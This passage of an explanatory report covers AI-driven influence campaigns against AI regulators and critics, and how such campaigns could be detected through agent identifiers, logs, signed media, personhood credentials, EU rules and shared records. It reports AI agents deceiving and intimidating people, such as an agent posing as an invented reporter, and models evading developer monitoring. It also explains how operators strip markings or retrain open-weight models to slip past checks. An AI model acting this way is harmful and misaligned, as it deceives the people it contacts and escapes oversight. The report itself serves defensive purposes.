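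Accusing someone of covert conduct requires stronger evidence, and the AI industry's accusers can also claim more than their evidence supports. Obsolete reports that Johnston found pornographic bot accounts boosting posts by organisations that Leading the Future backs. A close look shows that the accounts aren't real supporters, but anyone can buy that kind of boost, including an overenthusiastic contractor or an opponent who wants to embarrass the group. Spam bots also promote unrelated posts to look more natural. The bots therefore don't show who, if anyone, paid for the boost, but they are a reason to ask Leading the Future's vendors for their invoices.

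### The Hamilton 68 dashboard

In 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched Hamilton 68, a website that showed which topics were popular among some 600 Twitter accounts the Alliance linked to Russian influence. The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret. News organisations cited the website in many stories about what "Russian bots" were promoting.

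Twitter's staff identified the accounts on the list and concluded that many belonged to ordinary people in the United States, Canada and Britain. The journalist Matt Taibbi made this public in January 2023 by publishing internal emails. The Alliance replied that it had never said all the accounts were bots or under Russian control, and that journalists had ignored its explanations. Its published method did allow for people who spread Russian themes without knowing it.

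Both sides' versions of events can be largely right. It is easy to mistake an account that often agrees with a campaign for one that belongs to it. People who didn't know they were on the list couldn't object, and the Alliance's caveats didn't help readers who saw only "Russian bots" in a headline. An AI company that published a chart of topics promoted by "accounts linked to anti-AI influence", or a safety group that did the same for "industry-linked accounts", would risk the same problems.

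The mistake still damages unrelated people. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks AI safety researchers partly by pointing out that one of them, Aviv Ovadya, had been a fellow of the German Marshall Fund. The article doesn't show that Ovadya worked on the dashboard. It also lists public grants, past jobs and published opinions, and presents them as signs of a network that wants power over AI. Anyone may criticise those connections, but the people involved didn't hide them.

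### How far a campaign has spread

An investigator also has to decide whether a campaign matters enough to publicise. Ben Nimmo, now at OpenAI, introduced the Breakout Scale in 2020 to give investigators a common way to describe how far an operation has spread.

| Category | How far the campaign has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond the first community on each |
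| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media repeat its material |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that OpenAI put the Russian campaign around the International Burke Institute at the low end of category three. The campaign posted on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, which ruled out category one. It showed some signs of having reached real audiences, but most posts got few views. To reach category four, it would have needed a news organisation to treat its material as genuine, so later news stories exposing the institute don't count.

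The operators did some things the score doesn't measure. They listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. They also tried to place invented research papers on real academic websites. Brandt considers this infrastructure more notable than the campaign's reach.

Most known campaigns spread very little, and as DiResta puts it, "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*." *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed operations that used AI and found that the tools had increased their speed and scale, but quality stayed low and real engagement limited. In 2022, Twitter released data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the American midterm elections. DiResta and her colleagues found that 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets, or 84%, had no likes.

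High audience numbers can also be misleading. Shadow Play, a pro-China network of YouTube channels, had 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that it had failed to attract organic engagement. Operators can buy views, and a view may last only a few seconds.

A campaign against an AI regulator doesn't need a wide audience, so it could skip the middle of the scale. If forty fake accounts frightened a legislator into withdrawing the audit bill, the campaign would go straight from category one to category six. An investigator might never find out, because the legislator could give another reason for withdrawing the bill.

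### What persuasion experiments measure

Language models can change people's minds in experiments. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a person 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without that information, it did about as well as a person.

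Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger tests, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. According to their 2025 paper in *Science*, further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, while personalisation had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Conversations changed opinions more than written messages did, and over a third of the effect remained a month later.

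In another 2025 study, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a model about an election. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

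These effects are real, but they don't show what a campaign would achieve. The participants had agreed to take part and gave the model several minutes of attention. A fake account has to get that attention first, while other people argue back. If a conversation moves someone 4 points and a campaign has one with 1% of voters, the average shift among all voters is 0.04 points, too small for any ordinary poll to detect. A campaign aimed at six committee members might hold the attention of all six, but legislators and their aides know more about a bill than most participants in an experiment and may be harder to persuade.

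People may also believe a fake is real without changing their views. EU DisinfoLab describes a survey of nearly 1,000 people in the UK, who rated GPT-4's impersonations of discussion panellists as more authentic than the panellists' real answers. In about half the cases, the impersonation didn't match what the panellist had said. The result is relevant to fabricated quotations from a regulator, but the survey did not test whether the impersonations persuaded anyone.

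None of these experiments measured intimidation. A researcher who gets 500 hostile messages may keep the same opinion of the audit bill but decide not to testify. Tests that compare participants' opinions before and after a conversation can't detect that harm. Researchers also couldn't ethically test for intimidation by threatening some AI critics and leaving others alone.

### Publishing too early or too late

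Reporting on a failed campaign can give it an audience. Hardly anyone saw the China-linked posts about electricity bills before OpenAI reported on them. A journalist who reports that forty accounts accuse Dr Okafor of taking foreign money has to repeat the accusation, and some readers will remember it but forget that the accounts were fake. The journalist can reduce this risk by describing the accounts' behaviour first, leaving out their links and stating plainly what is known about Dr Okafor's funding.

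A premature accusation can also smear real critics. The residents who objected to the Utah data centre had to answer claims about China as well as argue about the project. An honest supporter of AI development would face the same problem if a safety group called them a paid shill.

Mistakes also make later findings easier to dismiss. Somebody running a real campaign can point to Hamilton 68 or O'Leary and say that investigators always see bots when people disagree with them. This argument works best against investigators who hide their method, so publishing the evidence, including any that contradicts their conclusion, gives some protection.

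But waiting has drawbacks. The New York Attorney General's findings about fake net-neutrality comments came more than three years after the vote. The person who ran MJ Rathbun deleted the machines that may have held the only complete logs. Acutus approached PauseAI two months before anyone exposed it, and in that time its invented reporter could contact other people who had no reason to be suspicious. A target who waits for certainty may spend months wondering whether hundreds of real people hate her.

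An investigator can warn people privately or publish part of the findings before there is enough evidence for a full accusation. A private warning to Dr Okafor, the senator and the platform needs less certainty than a news story, because it does little harm if it is wrong. It also gives the platform a chance to preserve its records. If the committee is about to vote, the investigator could then publish the narrow finding that forty accounts created in the same two weeks are coordinating, and say that the sponsor is unknown. The investigator should not name the trade association until the invoices turn up and the association has had a chance to reply.

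## What would make these campaigns easier to detect?

In the Okafor example, the investigator had to wait for a lawsuit to reveal the invoices. In several real cases, the evidence was in a company's private records, disappeared with a deleted server, or was scattered among targets who had each received one email. Some proposals would create new evidence, for instance by making AI agents carry identification, while others would help investigators keep and combine the traces that campaigns already leave. Better record-keeping and sharing will probably help more, because honest people will adopt identification long before covert operators do.

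### Identification for AI agents

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's emails, posts or web requests. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that a unique identifier for each agent could link an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that runs it.

The name an agent gives itself is weak evidence of who directed it. In a hypothetical case in *How to Count AIs* (2026), an agent that broke into a network appears in the logs as "Claude 6.1-Agent", a name it gave itself, but this doesn't establish that Anthropic told it to break in. A fingerprint of the model's weights is harder to fake, but every agent built on the same release shares it, so *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes it as only a partial identifier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends a separate identifier for each running copy.

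A digital signature would make the label hard to forge. The operator proves their identity to an issuer, which certifies a pair of keys for the agent, one secret and one public. The agent signs each message with the secret key. The recipient's software uses the public key to check that this agent sent the message and that nobody altered it. The recipient doesn't need to learn the operator's name, but a court could order the issuer to reveal it. If "Michael Chen" had signed his emails this way, PauseAI would have known in February that an agent was asking the questions and that the issuer could identify its operator.

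Identifiers would be most useful against an operator with many agents, because an issuer could link all of them. Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom MJ Rathbun attacked, warned that one person with a hundred agents could go after thousands of people, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an agent might split a harmful task among sub-agents, and that existing login tokens can't connect what an agent does on one service with what it does on another.

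A covert operator would leave the identifier out. A website built only for agents could turn away any visitor without one, but a senator's inbox also has to accept mail from people, and an agent's email without an identifier looks like an email from a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that it was too early to know whether identifier schemes would work at scale.

### Agent logs

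*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends logging each agent's actions, intermediate outputs and messages to other agents, with enough context to reconstruct what happened. For an attack on a researcher, the most important entries would be the operator's instructions and any changes to the agent's personality file, both of which are probably gone in the MJ Rathbun case.

An operator could edit a log before handing it over. To make this detectable, logging software can add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, and send the latest code every hour to an outside party, which wouldn't see the log's contents. Changing an old entry would change every later code, so the log would no longer match the codes the outside party holds. This method can't recover a log that the operator has destroyed or record an order that the operator gave through another channel.

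Keeping logs longer makes campaigns easier to investigate but increases the risk to users' privacy. Acutus emailed PauseAI in February and Johnston exposed Acutus in late April, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had a record of that exchange. But an agent's log can contain its user's medical questions or a journalist's sources, and the longer a company keeps it, the greater the chance that someone will steal or demand it.

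The EU has chosen targeted data preservation for some cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, allows the EU's AI Office to order companies under its direct supervision to retain data that it needs to check their compliance, but an order can't preserve data that was deleted before it arrived.

### Signed images, audio and video

C2PA is an industry standard for recording where media came from. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed the file, calculates a fingerprint of the contents, and signs both. If somebody changes the contents without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new signed entry, so a viewer can follow the file's history.

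The signature shows who vouched for the file, not whether the scene was staged. It is more useful for proving that one's own material is genuine than for exposing a fake. If Dr Okafor's university signs the recording of her testimony, a reporter can compare it with a doctored clip. The doctored clip will probably have no signature, but neither do most genuine videos.

Anyone can remove the signed record by taking a screenshot, and many websites strip it from uploads. A watermark in the image or sound can survive some of this copying. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) reports that Google, which supports C2PA, is also working with other AI companies, including OpenAI and NVIDIA, to promote trust across platforms. But most of the campaigns against AI regulators and critics described so far used text, and a text post on X has no file to carry a signed record.

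### Proof that a user is a person

Personhood credentials would let people prove that they are human without giving their name. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in a 2024 paper, and a typical design works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who has no credential yet. The applicant's phone then stores a secret that the issuer has certified.
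2. When the person joins a website, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a certified secret, without revealing which one.
3. The phone also combines the secret with the website's name to make a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on that site, so the site can limit them to one account. Another site sees a different pseudonym, and the two can't match them.

The credential shows that the account belongs to a person, but not who writes the posts. People could lend or sell their credentials, or let an agent use them. At an invented rental price of $20 each, credentials for the 8.5 million fake net-neutrality comments, which cost an industry group $4.2 million, would have cost $170 million. Credentials for the forty accounts that attacked Dr Okafor would cost $800. Personhood credentials would therefore be a good defence against mass fakery but would do little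 to stop a small campaign with a few well-chosen targets.

Credentials would also shut out people who can't or won't get one, as identity checks on public comments do. If websites accepted credentials from several issuers, they would exclude fewer people, but each person could hold more than one.

### What Europe now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, though generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet its requirement to mark their output. The Act distinguishes providers, who supply an AI system, from deployers, who use one professionally. In most influence campaigns, the operator would be the deployer.

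| Duty | Who must comply | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | Messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | Provider | Basic editing, such as correcting grammar |
| Label deepfakes, and generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Private emails; personal, non-professional use; text with human review and a named editor |

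The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add a requirement that providers design agents to disclose both that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. This bears directly on Acutus, because an agent that emailed a European campaigner as "Michael Chen" would break that rule. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and the EU's top court could read the law differently.

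Acutus would also have struggled to avoid the labelling duty if it had published for European readers after August, because it had an automated reviewer and no named editor. To be exempt, a publisher must have a person review the substance of an article, including the facts. Under the guidelines, it is not enough for a person to make superficial checks while another AI system does the review. The publisher must also make the responsible editor's identity and contact details public.

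The labelling rules leave out several likely attackers. Someone acting in a purely personal capacity who posts a fake video of a regulator has no duty to label it, although the AI provider must still mark the output. A company that commissions an advertising agency isn't a deployer if it has no control over how the agency uses AI, so a trade association could order a campaign and leave the labelling duty with its contractor. Platforms that only carry the material aren't deployers either.

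Companies can show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties by signing the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Its 190 signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The code requires signed metadata and a watermark for media, but only a watermark for plain text. It exempts text under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026). This exemption covers nearly every social media post and many emails.

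Because text watermarks are less reliable, providers may also restrict their text detectors to verified experts such as authorities, researchers, journalists and fact-checkers. The restriction makes it harder for operators to test their text against the detector until it passes, but it might also exclude a campaign group like PauseAI, which would have to ask a journalist or researcher for help.

Labelling laws could help investigators even though people running secret campaigns won't comply, because a regulator who finds an unlabelled site full of machine-written articles can act without first proving who paid for them.

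### Platform and provider records

Platforms hold the best evidence that accounts share devices or addresses. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions, including some at nonprofits, can ask for data that is already public. Vetted researchers can also apply for data that isn't public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. A national regulator checks the application and sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

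Vetted access could fill the biggest gap in outside research on coordination. Researchers could test, for example, whether accounts that look coordinated from their posts share an operator, and measure the false positive rate. This access suits research better than emergencies, because an application made in the week before a committee vote is unlikely to be approved in time. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to civic discourse. A smear against an American state senator wouldn't obviously qualify. Platforms may also resist. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

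Providers and platforms can also compare records. A platform that suspects a group of accounts could send a provider the text and times of their posts. If the provider found matching output, it could look at the customer's other requests, which might show who the next target was. Such exchanges already happen informally, as when OpenAI helped Meta find the network behind the International Burke Institute.

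Sharing evidence is one of the few measures that still helps when an operator divides the work among several companies, because the companies can then put together fragments that look harmless separately. The main danger is to innocent customers, which a company could reduce by circulating public posts first and revealing a customer's details only after finding evidence of deception. Outsiders couldn't tell whether companies were sharing evidence about their allies as readily as evidence about their critics, so an independent body would need to audit the exchanges.

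### What targets can preserve and share

If PauseAI and Encode had used a shared record of suspicious approaches, Nathan Calvin could have searched it for "Michael Chen" and immediately found PauseAI's earlier email. A similar record could have helped the editors who dealt with freelancers invented by Iran.

Suppose an operator emails 20 people and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming suspicious. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With a shared record, that person can warn the other 19 instead of protecting only themselves, and investigators can compare all 20 emails for common wording, timing and servers.

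The record is only as good as what people keep, and most people keep a screenshot.

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| The original email, with its full headers | The headers show which servers handled it, and many mail services add a signature that reveals later changes |
| The link to a post and the account's permanent number, if visible | An operator can rename the account |
| The web page and its code files, plus a copy in a public archive | The operator may remove revealing code, as Acutus could have done |
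| The time of each message, with the time zone | Investigators can compare it with other targets' messages and with company records |
| Payment offers, contracts and briefing documents | They may identify the client |
| The visitor logs of the target's own website | An agent may have collected material there before the attack |

Targets should save this material before reporting an account, because a successful report may get the posts removed. They can then ask the platform to preserve its own records. They should also write down what they knew at the time and keep messages that point to an innocent explanation, such as a reply from a real editor.

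A shared record could easily become a blacklist. An honest reporter who asks loaded questions might be listed and find that nobody in AI policy will talk to him, or someone running a campaign might submit false reports about a real critic. The record should therefore describe messages without assigning guilt, restrict access to personal details, and let people correct entries about themselves. It would also be more credible if industry groups and safety campaigners could both contribute, since both could be targets.

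### Would a campaign be a reportable incident?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident". California's law is already in force, and the New York one takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The definitions in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* are nearly identical. An incident must involve one of these:

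- Somebody gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises. This means that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in certain kinds of incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

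An ordinary influence campaign meets none of these tests. Forty accounts could ruin Dr Okafor's reputation and defeat the audit bill without injuring anyone. Extortion by an unsupervised model is listed as a kind of incident that could be catastrophic, but it must still meet the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The AISI agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer would not qualify either, because it deceived the maintainer rather than the model's developer.

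An agent campaigning on its own could qualify in extreme circumstances, such as if it hid its activity from its developer's monitoring in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe, or if it escaped control and provoked somebody into attacking a researcher. Lawyers could argue over whether the loss of control "caused" the researcher's injury.

If an incident did qualify, a developer would have to report it to California within 15 days of discovering it, and to New York within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it had happened. Members of the public can report incidents too, so Dr Okafor could describe the attack to either state, but the agency wouldn't have to review her report. The reports are exempt from public records laws. Each state will publish anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, but a target is unlikely to learn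 from them who attacked her.

### What developers test in their own models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tracks before it releases a model. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion, along with cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. In one test, graders compared a model's arguments with people's replies in a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. OpenAI reported that its o1 model ranked at about the 80th to 90th percentile of the human writers. In other tests, one model had to persuade another to give it money or say a secret word.

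In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. Under the new criteria, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, new, severe (something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive the models were becoming.

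OpenAI has a point about severity, since nobody has shown that a persuasive chatbot could cause harm on that scale. Its investigations have also exposed campaigns, but they begin after a model is released and can't detect operators who use other companies' models. Removing persuasion from the framework also removed a threshold that could have delayed a release.

The EU and Google DeepMind went the opposite way in 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, lists harmful manipulation as a risk that developers of the most advanced models must assess. Its definition covers manipulating important decision-makers as well as large populations, so it fits a campaign aimed at legislators. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework that September and reported that its Gemini 3 Pro model had not reached the critical level. Anthropic studied persuasion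 separately in 2024, but the safety reports published with its 2025 models (system cards) focused more on whether models would deceive or blackmail people on their own initiative.

These persuasion scores wouldn't help anyone recognise a campaign. A more relevant test would be to ask a model to operate forty invented personas in a campaign against a named researcher, then record whether it refused and how far it got. Developers could also publish samples of each new model's writing at release, because a classifier that hasn't been trained on a new model's text can miss nearly all of it, as Nakajima and Mizuno found with Muse-Glimmer. Campaign operators could use the samples too, but they can already generate as many as they like.

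### Anonymity and free speech

Many of these measures would make it harder to speak anonymously. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets, partly because anonymity protects unpopular speakers from retaliation. An AI company employee who wants to warn a regulator needs the same protection, and she may use an AI agent to disguise her writing style.

Supporters of identifiers can answer that the label belongs to the agent and that recipients needn't see the operator's name. But many companies that sell identity systems treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026). The paper argues that accountability doesn't require giving up so much privacy, and describes a "split-knowledge" design in China's national system for agent identity. In such designs, no single organisation can connect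 an agent to a person. One might know the person's name and another only a pseudonym, so they would have to cooperate to identify the operator. This protects a critic only if the organisations are independent, which is doubtful when the same government can give orders to both.

Labels may also lead readers to dismiss honest writing. The EU exempts grammar correction and minor polishing, but not translation. A French campaigner who translates her article with AI can avoid a visible label if a person reviews the translation and she takes responsibility for it, but the translation's hidden mark may still count against her.

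### Measures that fail against open-weight models

Article 50 covers open-source AI systems but not models on their own. The Commission encourages, but does not require, the makers of those models to add markings. An operator who downloads a model and builds a private system around it is supposed to follow the rules, but can remove any marking, and nobody else sees the prompts. Free agent software such as OpenClaw might count as a system, which the law covers, or as a component, which it doesn't.

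| Measure | Against an operator with an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Fail, unless the website refuses agents without them |
| Provider logs | Fail, because there is no provider |
| Marks on generated text and media | Fail if the operator removes them |
| Developers' tests and refusals | Fail if the operator retrains the model |
| Signed originals of real recordings | Work |
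| Personhood credentials | Work as well as they do against any other model |
| Platform data | Works if the accounts share devices, addresses or habits |
| Shared records among targets | Work |

The measures that still work rely on the operator's need for accounts, an audience or replies from real people, and don't depend on the model. Some operators also rent computers to run their models, and the rental company will have a payment record even if it never sees a prompt.
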